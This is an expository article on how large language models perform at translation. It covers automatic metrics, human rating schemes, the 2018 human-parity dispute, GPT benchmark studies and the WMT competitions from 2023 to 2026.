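# How well large language models translate: benchmark tests, the WMT competitions and comparisons with human translators

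## How translation quality is measured

For most of the past decade, the best translation software used neural machine translation (NMT), in which a network is trained only to translate. Since 2023, large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose networks behind chatbots, have taken the top places in rankings based on human judgments. Many of those rankings come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which started as a workshop in 2006. Its general task compares systems on newly collected texts. How much a ranking means depends on who or what scored the translations.

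An NMT system learns from sentences paired with their translations. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the source sentence into numbers. The decoder uses those numbers and the words already produced to write the translation word by word. Training adjusts the whole network to make the human translations in the data as probable as possible. The Microsoft system that Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) describe in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* started with about 18 million such pairs and translated each sentence separately. An LLM learns mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text in many languages, and it translates when instructed to. The instruction in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) tells the model to act as a professional translator, names the two languages and asks for one translation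 with no commentary. An LLM can take in a whole document and follow extra requests, such as one about tone. It also makes errors of its own. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) found outputs that copied long stretches of the source or were in the wrong language.

### Automatic metrics

The oldest metrics still in common use count overlap with a human reference, a translation that professionals made of the same text. BLEU looks at runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length n it takes the share pₙ of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and combines the four:

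BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words, so a word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit.

A wrong translation can overlap more with the reference than a correct one does. Suppose the French sentence is "Le médecin a annulé le rendez-vous de jeudi" and the reference is "The doctor cancelled Thursday's appointment". The output "The doctor postponed Thursday's appointment" shares four of its five words with the reference but gets the main fact wrong. "The physician called off the appointment set for Thursday" is correct, but only "the" and "appointment" match exactly. Hassan and colleagues considered comparison with references close to useless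 for judging human translations, or machine translations of nearly human quality, because good translations of the same sentence can differ so much.

Trained metrics are meant to depend less on exact wording. COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors and computes a score from them, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on ratings that people had given to earlier WMT translations, so using "physician" instead of "doctor" should lower the score only slightly. But a bad reference still distorts the score, and nobody knows how well such metrics work in languages with few ratings. The WMT organisers used a variant of chrF instead for Bhojpuri and Maasai in 2025.

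Quality estimation scores a translation against the source alone, so it works where no reference exists and isn't affected by poor references. Its well-known risk is that it can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. Kocmi and colleagues tested whether a system might also score well on the quality-estimation metric CometKiwi-XL by copying the source untranslated. Untranslated source text averaged 0.23, compared with 0.55 for reference translations.

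The newest method is to ask an LLM to score the translation. In GEMBA, the best-known version, a prompt gives the model the source and the translation and asks for a rating; a later variant has it mark errors first. The prompt can name the target language, which addresses the problem of translations in the wrong language. But when research teams built test cases to fool automatic scorers for the 2025 evaluation task, Lavie and colleagues report, scorers of all kinds still gave high scores to fluent but irrelevant text, showed systematic gender bias and agreed poorly with human ratings on low-resource languages, those with little digital text to train on. Any metric also loses value once developers tune their systems to it, as the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns.

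Each year, WMT tests how well these scores match human ones by comparing metrics with its annotators' ratings. The 2026 figures below cover eight language directions. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces them from WMT's official findings. The passage column gives the correlation between the gap in a metric's scores for two translations and the gap in the annotators' scores. The system column measures how well the metric and the annotators agree about which of two systems is better, allowing for how clear the difference is. A perfect score in either column is 1.

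| Metric | Kind | Passages | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | trained, with reference | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | overlap | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| gemba-poly, on Llama 3.3 70B | LLM judge | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
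| xCOMET-XXL | trained, with reference | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi-22 | quality estimation | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The best LLM judges clearly outperform other metrics on single passages, but they are only slightly better than chrF at ranking whole systems, with trained metrics in between. One LLM judge, running on the older Llama 3.3 model, averaged below chrF in the Tencent team's table, although the team write that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly beat conventional metrics.

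The lead on passages is also new. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that LLM judges led at ranking translation systems but trailed chrF and two other simple reference-based metrics on individual passages. WMT changed its measure of passage-level agreement between the two years, which may explain some of the reversal. Developers have still moved to LLM judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), on a translation model from the company Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to rate accuracy and fluency separately and averages the two ratings.

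*XQ-MEval* (2026) built translations of controlled quality in several languages and found that metrics scored translations of equal quality differently depending on the language. A benchmark's average score across many languages can therefore be misleading, even if the metric ranks systems sensibly within each language.

### Human judgement

Researchers judge all these metrics against human ratings, which themselves vary a lot. When the Hunyuan team had ten annotators score the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, the ten scores for a given translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points on average. WMT has changed its human evaluation methods over the years largely to get more consistent scores at an affordable cost.

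In direct assessment (DA), the official WMT method from 2017, an annotator rates a translation by setting a slider between 0 and 100. In 2022 the organisers added descriptions along the scale, adapted from the Scalar Quality Metric (SQM), and they used this combination, DA+SQM, again in 2023. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives the original SQM labels, on a scale from 0 to 6. A 6 means that the meaning and grammar are both correct, a 4 means that the translation keeps most of the meaning but has a few grammar mistakes, a 2 means that significant parts are missing, and a 0 means that almost none of the meaning is preserved. DA is quick, and any competent bilingual can do it. But the scores vary widely, so a campaign needs many of them, and annotators tend to respond more to how smoothly a text reads than to whether it is accurate.

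Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scores a translation by its errors rather than by an overall impression. A trained annotator highlights each error, assigns it a category such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and labels it major or minor. A fixed formula then converts these labels into a score. Freitag and colleagues set a penalty of 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to annotate. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 as the best compromise between keeping rankings stable and distinguishing between systems.

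Professional translators then applied MQM to ten English-to-German and ten Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 WMT competition. WMT's own raters, a mix of researchers, translators and crowd workers, had ranked a human translation last in both directions. Under MQM, every human translation ranked above every machine translation. The three human translations into German received 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 penalty points per passage, and the best machine translation received 2.02, so the measured gap between machines and people depends on which human translation is used for comparison.

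MQM needs trained experts and can cost up to ten times as much per passage as DA+SQM. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper compromise in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). Annotators highlight errors as major or minor without sorting them into categories. Then, with the highlighted errors still visible, they score the whole passage from 0 to 100. WMT's 2025 guidance described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect.

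If the French sentence about the doctor is translated as "The doctor postponed the appointment of Thursday", an MQM annotator marks "postponed" as a major accuracy error and "the appointment of Thursday", which is clumsy but clear, as a minor style error. The penalty is 5 + 1 = 6, which WMT usually writes as −6. An ESA annotator marks the same two spans and then gives an overall score, perhaps 45. A stricter annotator might choose 25 because the error could affect the patient. If the sentence appears in a paragraph with nine flawless ones, the MQM penalty is still 6, but the ESA score for the paragraph might be 85. MQM totals grow with the length of a text. ESA scores do not, but they depend on the annotator's judgment of how much the errors matter to the text as a whole.

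Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on twelve machine systems and one human translation from the 2023 English–German test. ESA ranked 94.9% of pairs in the same order as WMT's earlier MQM campaign, and a new round of MQM agreed with the earlier one no more often. DA+SQM agreed less often and put the human translation in the second group, whereas MQM had ranked it alone at the top. But the number of errors marked per passage varied widely, from 0.45 and 1.00 for two groups of ESA annotators to 3.37 in the earlier MQM campaign. Scores from different campaigns are therefore not comparable, even for the same translations. ESA and MQM also record errors but capture little about style, a gap that matters most for literature.

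A newer variant shows the annotator several translations of the same document side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested it on English–Japanese output with professional translators. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the average gap between two annotators' scores from 20 points to 17. That is still a lot of disagreement on a single passage, so only averages over many passages can separate systems of similar quality.

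### Rank ranges and clusters

Because the scores are noisy, WMT doesn't rank systems by their averages alone. It runs a significance test on the passage scores of each pair of systems, typically a Wilcoxon test at the 5% level, and uses the results to give each system a range of ranks. A system's best rank is one more than the number of systems significantly better than it, and its worst rank is the total number of systems minus the number significantly worse than it.

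For example, four systems might average 88, 86, 84 and 75. The first is significantly better than the third and fourth but not the second, so its rank range is 1–2. The second is significantly better than only the fourth, and no system is significantly better than it, so its range is 1–3. The third is significantly worse than the first and significantly better than the fourth, so its range is 2–3. The fourth is significantly worse than all the others, so it ranks 4.

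A cluster boundary goes only where every system above it significantly beats every system below it. Here the only boundary is between the third and fourth systems, so the first three form the top cluster even though the first is significantly better than the third. Systems in the same cluster can therefore differ in quality, and systems are more likely to share a cluster when there are fewer ratings or the ratings vary more.

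### The 2018 parity dispute

That weakness was central to a dispute that still shapes how researchers compare machine and human translation. Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft defined human parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between human and machine scores on a test set. They had bilingual crowd workers rate Chinese–English news translations by direct assessment, one sentence at a time. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation made from scratch averaged 68.5, which put them in the same significance cluster. WMT's own reference translation scored 62.1, two clusters lower. The team claimed parity but cautioned that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text. The study was careful by the standards of the time, with repeated evaluation campaigns and checks for inattentive raters.

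In reply, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) published *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, for which they asked professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as whole articles. When the translators judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, they preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 comparisons where they chose a winner, which was not a significant difference. For whole articles they preferred it in 104 of 178, which was significant. In one six-sentence article about an app, for example, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used three different names, one of which referred to Twitter instead of WeChat. Each sentence might seem acceptable on its own, but the inconsistency is visible in the whole article. Professionals judged both the sentences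 and the articles, so the change in results came from the context and not from the judges' skill.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) examined where the test sentences came from. Half of the "Chinese" source text was originally written in English and had been translated into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and so easier to translate again. The study's judges ranked the human translation significantly higher for sentences first written in Chinese. They ranked the machine translation slightly higher for those first written in English, but that difference was not significant. When the team re-analysed Microsoft's own ratings for the Chinese originals alone, the human translation was again significantly better.

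They also compared two professional translators with three bilingual researchers who had no translation training. The professionals saw a wider gap in quality between human and machine translations, and they agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The non-experts' ratings alone showed no significant difference on texts originally written in Chinese. This is weak evidence because it comes from five judges and one language pair, but the results of a larger, later study by Freitag and colleagues pointed the same way.

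Toral and colleagues also found faults in the human translations, some bad enough to suggest an inexperienced translator or lightly corrected machine output. They urged that experienced professionals translate test sets from scratch. WMT has since adopted much of this advice. The 2025 general task used only texts first written in the source language and showed annotators passages in the context of their documents. Its judges were more mixed, with professional translators for some languages, paid crowd workers tested as bilinguals for others, and a team that included students for Czech.

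## Benchmark tests of GPT models and their successors

### GPT models before GPT-4

*How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?*, by Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues at Microsoft, was the first broad comparison of GPT models with dedicated translation systems. It tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002, its successor text-davinci-003, and ChatGPT on WMT test sets made from texts first written in the source language. The paper appeared in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 was released, so it has no results for GPT-4, although people often cite it as evidence about that model.

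The study covered 18 directions: to and from English for Czech, German, Japanese, Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian, Icelandic and Hausa, plus French–German both ways. In each direction the team compared GPT with the top-ranked WMT system and with Microsoft Translator, an NMT service. Most of the test texts came from the 2022 competition. The models are unlikely to have seen these texts, because their training data ended in June 2021.

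The team first tested the three models on eight translation directions, with no example translations in the prompt, and their scores differed a lot. From English to Russian, text-davinci-003 scored 86.7 on COMET-22 and ChatGPT scored 77.6. The team used text-davinci-003 for all later tests.

They then tested prompts with zero, one or five example translations. They picked the examples at random, from the million training pairs whose two sides matched best in meaning, or from the same million by similarity to the sentence being translated. Examples made little difference to translation into English but improved translation out of English, where a single good example brought most of the gain. Choosing examples similar to the sentence being translated brought no further benefit.

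From German to English, GPT with five examples scored 85.4 on COMET-22, just ahead of the best WMT system (85.0) and Microsoft Translator (84.7). From English to Icelandic it scored only 77.9, while the best WMT system scored 86.8 and Microsoft Translator 84.3. The gap was much smaller from Icelandic to English, where GPT scored 84.4 and the best system 87.0, so the model mainly had trouble producing Icelandic rather than understanding it. For Hausa, GPT trailed the best WMT system in both directions but beat Microsoft Translator.

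For the document-level test, the team gave GPT between one and 32 sentences of German or English at a time. From English to German, COMET-22 rose from 85.6 for single sentences to 86.5 for blocks of sixteen, and the gain from German to English was about half as large. Blocks of 32 also reduced the number of requests to the model from 2,037 to 187. But GPT sometimes merged lines or skipped sentences, so the team had to realign its output before scoring it. The metrics still scored single sentences or short windows, so they could hardly detect the kind of inconsistency across an article that Läubli and colleagues had found.

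Professional translators also compared GPT's output with that of the best WMT systems, using 425 pairs of translations and five annotators per direction. They rated single sentences on the DA+SQM scale without a reference translation. GPT scored higher from Czech to English, from German to French, and in both directions between Chinese and English. It was about level in most other high-resource directions and clearly behind for Icelandic and Hausa. The Czech result contradicts the COMET-22 scores, which were 86.9 for GPT and 89.0 for the WMT system. On CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, the two systems were level.

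The last experiment combined the two kinds of system. Microsoft Translator translated everything, and GPT's translations replaced its output for the half of the sentences that scored below the median on CometKiwi. This did nearly as well as running both systems on every sentence and keeping the translation with the higher CometKiwi score. That second method beat each system alone on COMET-22 in all twelve directions tested, by up to 1.6 points. Some of that gain may come from choosing translations with one metric and scoring them with a closely related one from the same developer.

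### Freer wording and lower BLEU

GPT did much worse on BLEU than in the translators' judgments. From Chinese to English, GPT with no examples slightly outscored the best WMT system on COMET-22 (81.6 against 81.0) but was far behind on BLEU (25.0 against 33.5). Hendy and colleagues traced much of the difference to style. GPT's English was more fluent than Microsoft Translator's, strayed further from the source's word order, and left more source words without a direct counterpart. For example, Microsoft Translator kept the German order in "With the exception of E 95 02, all locomotives were dismantled", while GPT wrote "All locomotives were dismantled except for the E 95 02".

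If GPT changes the German word order and the human reference keeps it, fewer of the word sequences in GPT's translation match the reference, even if both are correct. References may also resemble the output of NMT systems for reasons unrelated to quality. Chinese news reports often follow set formulas, and a system trained on many translated reports learns to reproduce the usual English version. On Chinese news, GPT trailed the best WMT system by 8 BLEU points but by only 0.4 on COMET-22.

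In *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?*, Raunak, Menezes and colleagues (2023), from the same company, used human annotators to check the difference. Bilingual annotators compared 100 pairs of translations in each of six translation directions and chose the more literal one. They chose Microsoft Translator's version 277 times and GPT's 193 times, and judged the rest equally literal. They chose Microsoft Translator's more often in every direction, though sometimes by a margin of only four pairs. Each direction had a single annotator, so the overall tendency is more reliable than the result for any one direction.

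Freer wording can be better for translating idioms. Given "He survived by the skin of his teeth", an NMT system produced a French sentence about the skin of his teeth, while GPT-3 wrote "Il a survécu de justesse" ("He only just survived"). In artificial sentences built around idioms, text-davinci-002 beat Microsoft Translator by 5.9 points on a quality-estimation metric, but it scored slightly lower in similar sentences built around names or plain descriptive phrases. One explanation the team offer for the literal NMT translations is that these systems learn from translations collected from the web, many of them very literal and some produced by older translation software.

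Translating more freely also has drawbacks. GPT added full stops that the source lacked, and in one case it dropped a placeholder. Hendy and colleagues thought that some of the unmatched words in translations from English probably reflected lost meaning rather than better style.

### ChatGPT in 203 languages

Icelandic and Hausa were the only low-resource languages in the Microsoft study. In *ChatGPT MT*, Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT's translations from English into 203 languages using FLORES-200, a public set of about 2,000 English sentences from Wikipedia with translations into some 200 languages. They compared ChatGPT mainly with NLLB, an open NMT system that Meta built for the same range of languages.

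NLLB scored higher than ChatGPT in 169 of the 201 languages with scores for both, or 84.1%. With five examples in the prompt, ChatGPT scored higher in 47% of the high-resource languages but only 6% of the low-resource ones. These comparisons used chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, because trained metrics do not support many of the languages. Since chrF++ measures overlap with a reference translation, it probably lowered ChatGPT's scores slightly for freer wording, but that cannot explain a score of 15.0 against NLLB's 50.0 in Tsonga, a language of southern Africa. Without examples, ChatGPT produced the requested language only 72% of the time.

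The team trained statistical models to predict ChatGPT's score relative to NLLB's from features of each language. The number of Wikipedia pages in the language was by far the best predictor, with about half of the total feature importance. The second best was the average number of tokens per sentence. Tokens are the pieces into which ChatGPT splits text, and its tokenizer breaks some rare scripts into several tokens per character. Script itself added little to the predictions once the models included these features. ChatGPT did worst, relative to NLLB, in Niger-Congo languages with fewer than about 3,700 Wikipedia pages. The Niger-Congo family includes most of the languages of sub-Saharan Africa.

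The team could afford to test GPT-4 on only 20 languages. It averaged 6.5 points more than ChatGPT, with the largest gains in low-resource languages, and beat NLLB in five of the 20. In Hausa, GPT-4 scored 40.3, compared with 22.4 for ChatGPT and 53.5 for NLLB.

### Scores in late 2026

Tencent compared *Hy-MT3*, a family of translation models it released in November 2026, with the strongest general-purpose models. Two of the tests use FLORES-200. One covers 33 well-supported languages, and the other pairs 64 "lower-resource" languages with English or Chinese. A third test uses texts from the 2026 WMT competition. The table gives scores out of 100 from GEMBA, run on the open model GPT-OSS-120B with access to a reference translation. The FLORES-200 columns average the scores for translation into and out of English. The first four models reasoned at length before answering, and the others translated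 directly.

| Model | Well-supported languages | Lower-resource languages | WMT 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92.3 | 89.4 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.1 | 89.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | 91.4 | 87.2 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 87.5 | 78.4 | 67.0 |
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion | 86.6 | 74.1 | 70.4 |
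| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.6 | 56.4 | 58.3 |
| Hy-MT2, 1.8 billion | 83.7 | 30.1 | 55.8 |

The strongest models score only two to four points lower on the lower-resource languages, while Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, scores 27 points lower. In 2023 a dedicated translation system was the safer choice for most languages outside the top group. The best general models now outscore Microsoft Translator by about ten points on the lower-resource set, although Tencent did not test NLLB.

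Model size matters less than these gaps suggest. Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3 both come in a version with 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Hy-MT2 supported 38 languages, and Hy-MT3 added the 64 in the lower-resource test. The small version's score on those 64 languages rose from 30.1 to 74.1. A small model can therefore translate many more languages acceptably if its developers train it on them, which fits the link that Robinson and colleagues found between translation quality and the amount of text available.

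These 64 languages are not a fair sample of the world's low-resource languages. They include Greek, Swedish, Danish and Romanian, which have plenty of digital text, and only five African languages: Afrikaans, Amharic, Malagasy, Somali and Swahili. Swahili is the only one from the Niger-Congo family, the family on which ChatGPT had done worst. Tencent also left three very small languages, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami, out of its WMT test. Averaging the two directions also hides some weakness, since models may be much better at translating from a language than into it, as GPT was with Icelandic.

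The choice of judge affects which model ranks first. Tencent's main metric, TransRubric, averages the scores of two LLM judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That model came first in every part of the general translation tests under TransRubric, but in none under GEMBA. The judge appears to favour its own translations, so the table uses GEMBA. Automatic scorers are weak on low-resource languages and in comparisons between languages, so a difference of two points between the columns means little. However, the gap of more than 30 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 E2B on the same languages is too large to dismiss.

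Tencent's commercial interest is a reason to doubt how close its own models come to the leaders, but less of a reason to doubt the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude and Gemini, since the company gains nothing by making competitors look good.

### Memorised sentences and easy ones

FLORES-200 has been public since 2022, so models may have trained on it. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a model known to have been trained on FLORES-200. Its BLEU scores into several languages, including Tamil, were implausibly high, between 40 and 90. On two other test sets, it scored close to zero from English into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. The team also found that leaked test data in one translation direction can inflate scores in many others. When they deliberately overtrained a clean model, Llama 3.1, on FLORES sentences paired with English, its BLEU scores also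 rose by up to 16 points for most language pairs it had not trained on, because it had memorised the target sentences.

Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in 32 open models. For their benchmark, *CULTIVAR*, they rewrote 200 FLORES sentences for 27 combinations of language and place. They replaced the people, places and events with local ones but kept the sentence structure, so a memorised translation would no longer fit. When the models translated the new sentences into English, most BLEU scores moved by less than two points and the ranking hardly changed. Two models lost more than eight points, a sign that they may have overfitted to the original test.

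Memorisation therefore looks like a problem with a few models rather than the general reason for high scores. But *CULTIVAR* tested only open models and only translation into English, so it cannot rule out memorisation by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The lower scores on the WMT 2026 texts do not show whether these models relied on memorisation, because those texts also differ in difficulty and cover a different mix of languages.

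FLORES-200 has also become too easy to show much difference between good systems, at least between Chinese and English. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), also at Tencent, ran 22 systems on it for *HardMTBench*, and their GEMBA scores from Chinese to English were all within eight points of each other. They then built a test from 10,000 sentence pairs chosen for specialist terms and subject knowledge, and the range doubled to nearly 16 points. GPT-5.5 fell from 94.9 to 91.4, and Microsoft Translator from 89.4 to 77.8. Two models with similar FLORES scores may differ a lot when translating a contract or a patient's notes.

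### Tests from outside the industry

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, University of Tübingen, 2026) reports a much larger drop for low-resource languages. Its test needs no reference translations. A model translates an English passage through a chain of four languages and back into English, and an LLM judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the result with the original. A score of at least 80 on an MQM-style scale counts as a pass. One low-resource chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the other through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

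Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.0% of the time on chains of high-resource languages and 59.2% on the low-resource chains. The next best model on the low-resource chains, Gemma 4 31B, passed 32.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without extended reasoning, passed 81.3% of the time on the high-resource chains and 1.0% on the low-resource ones. The South American chain was the harder of the two low-resource chains, and Gemini passed 40.0% of the time on it.

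These figures conflict with Tencent's less than they seem to. Each passage in the Tübingen test goes through five translations, so errors accumulate. If each step independently preserved the meaning 90% of the time, only 59% of passages would keep their meaning through all five. The chains also include Hausa, Quechua and Guarani, none of which is among Tencent's 64 languages. The models were older too, since the test came out in April 2026, and they included no Claude model and none of OpenAI's closed models. The test is still good evidence that quality falls sharply somewhere beyond the languages Tencent tested, though it cannot show exactly where in a chain the meaning was lost.

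A test on medical documents gave a more favourable result. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) covers four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and eight languages. The models preserved meaning as well in the low-resource languages as in the others, but their wording in the low-resource languages overlapped less with professional translations. The study attributes the lower overlap to different but accurate phrasing. Some of it could also come from real errors, because the study, like the Tübingen test, judged meaning after translation back into English, and a model may turn its own unnatural wording back into good English. Ratings by people who read the target language come mainly from WMT, whose annotators have judged translations into Maasai, Bhojpuri and Icelandic.

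## The WMT competitions from 2023 to 2026

WMT's general task follows much the same plan each year. The organisers collect recent texts, which lowers the risk that a model has trained on them, and usually pay agencies to translate them. Teams receive only the source texts and have a short time to translate them (two weeks in 2026). The organisers also run the texts through online translation services and LLMs whose developers have not entered. Paid annotators score the output without knowing which system produced it, and they usually score the agency's translation the same way. Small open models can also compete among themselves in a constrained track, which had a limit of 20 billion parameters in 2026.

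### 2023 and 2024

In 2023, the WMT organisers concluded that LLMs were "here but not quite there yet". GPT-4 did well in most language pairs but was not clearly better than the other systems. For English–German, the human translation ranked lower under the official DA+SQM scores than under MQM.

In 2024 LLMs moved clearly ahead. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 language pairs, with entries from 28 teams plus eight LLMs and four online services that the organisers added. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine of the 11 pairs, and Unbabel-Tower70B, the best system from a participating team, won eight. A pair can have more than one winner because several systems can share the top cluster. Most teams had also built their systems on an LLM, generally by training it further for translation.

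Human references reached the top cluster in seven of the 11 pairs. The best English-to-Spanish systems were close to flawless, which made them hard to rank. The organisers had switched from DA+SQM to ESA that year, and ESA separated the systems into 37% more clusters with half as many annotations. They had also stopped splitting texts into sentences, so systems and annotators worked with whole paragraphs.

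### Harder texts in 2025

For 2025 the organisers chose texts that were likely to be hard to translate. They used a model that predicts, from the source text alone, how well machines will translate it, and kept the news articles, speech clips and social media posts with the lowest predicted quality. People then removed any that were hard only because they were garbled. For English news the organisers used only opinion pieces, which tend to have more complex language than plain reporting.

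Annotators judged translations in 16 language pairs, and 36 of the 60 systems came from participating teams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system in 14 pairs. Every pair except English–Italian had a human reference translation, which reached the top cluster in six of the 15. In the other nine, the reference fell below the top cluster, which means that at least one machine system scored significantly higher. In Icelandic, however, the reference scored 87.5, well above the best machine system's 77.6.

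Speech was the hardest kind of text in both 2024 and 2025, while literary passages scored highest in 2025. The 2025 speech texts were software-generated transcripts of YouTube clips lasting 30 to 50 seconds. Kocmi and colleagues think transcription errors probably caused the low scores. Teams could work from the original recordings instead, but a system that used only the transcript could not recover words the software had transcribed wrongly. For the Czech clips, the human translators first corrected the transcript against the video, so their advantage over a text-only system came partly from a better source text.

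Outside researchers also contributed six special test sets in 2025 and found that leading systems still had trouble with non-standard input, complex sentences, specialist terms and, in some languages, choosing the right grammatical gender.

### Maasai, Bhojpuri and Egyptian Arabic

Three of the target languages added in 2025 tested LLMs where software scores are least reliable. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, annotators scored both the best machine system and the human reference below 10 out of 100. The paid translator's work may have been close to unusable, but the annotators also barely agreed with one another, so the ratings may be at fault. The results cannot show which system translates Maasai best, or whether any of them translates it acceptably.

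Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the human reference in Bhojpuri, which is spoken in northern India and Nepal. This is stronger evidence for LLMs than the Maasai result because the Bhojpuri annotators, unlike the Maasai annotators, distinguished good translations from bad ones. But the comparison used only one reference, which may also have been poor, as the Hindi reference was the year before.

Systems translating into Egyptian Arabic often drifted into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. An Egyptian reader would understand it, but the task required the dialect. Systems have far more written text to learn from in Standard Arabic, and in 2026 they also drifted into better-documented languages when translating into some other languages.

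### The 2026 competition

The organisers changed a lot for the 2026 round, held in Budapest. WMT (2026) lists 23 language pairs in its task description and attaches instructions to each text. These might ask for a formal tone, supply a glossary, or require the system to keep a web page's formatting intact. Annotators compare several translations side by side and count a failure to follow the instructions as a translation error. The organisers also stopped using software scores to decide which systems people would judge. They chose "dynamic sampling" instead, which adjusts how much annotation each system gets as results come in and is related to the approach in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026).

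*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of the human scores. It recomputes the results for 44 systems across 16 of the 23 language pairs. No machine system stood out. The six strongest were the general models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT. They scored within about three points of one another on the passages they shared with the team's own entry.

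UvA-MT, from the University of Amsterdam, involved no new training. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translated a document and then revised the translation seven times. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each model's eight versions in pairs, judging every pair in both orders because LLM judges often favour whichever translation comes first. The version with the most wins from each model went into a final comparison to choose between the two. This took 142 comparisons per document, and the result was about as good as a plain translation by GPT-5.5.

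Human translation from scratch came first overall. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects machine output, came eighth, below six of the participating systems, when Kanojia and colleagues averaged the scores over passages, but second when they averaged over documents. Averaging over passages gives much more weight to software, because a software document could contribute up to 37 passages and a speech clip only one.

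The lead for translation from scratch is weaker evidence than it looks. Human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs, and different systems had different passages scored, so a machine's average might include harder languages or texts than the human average. The human translators' consistency on speech is more informative. Their translations from scratch averaged 83.4 on spoken texts and 83.8 on everything else, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 88.6 on plain text documents to 74.7 on those that came with a video or a screenshot. The two comparisons divide the texts differently, but both fit the view that machines lose points when the transcript is wrong or the meaning depends on a picture.

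The 2026 results also include several languages with less digital text than German or Japanese. The six leading systems averaged roughly 82 in Armenian, Kazakh and Icelandic, 77 in Belarusian and 69 in German. These figures are estimated from the gaps that Kanojia and colleagues report between their own entry and the leaders. The averages don't show that LLMs translate into Kazakh better than into German, because the German sample was small and each language had its own annotators, who may have been stricter or more lenient. But in the other four languages, annotators gave the leading systems scores well above 66, which is "good" on WMT's scale, and far above the Maasai result.

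WMT added three harder targets in 2026: Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages of Italy, and Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia. None of them is in the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues analysed. Some entries suggest that teams did not expect an LLM alone to be enough. According to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, Flammie Pirinen built a Northern Sámi system from dictionaries and hand-written rules, a method older than NMT. The LiLa team, which worked on Ligurian and Ladin, wrote about "the limits of LLM adaptation" for the two languages.

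### Systems that win on software scores

WMT usually publishes a ranking based on automatic metrics before human annotators finish their work. In both 2024 and 2025, the top system in that ranking did worse in the human evaluation. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B had the best automatic scores in every language pair but won only eight of the 11 in the human evaluation. In 2025, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics in all but one pair, but annotators placed it well below the leaders.

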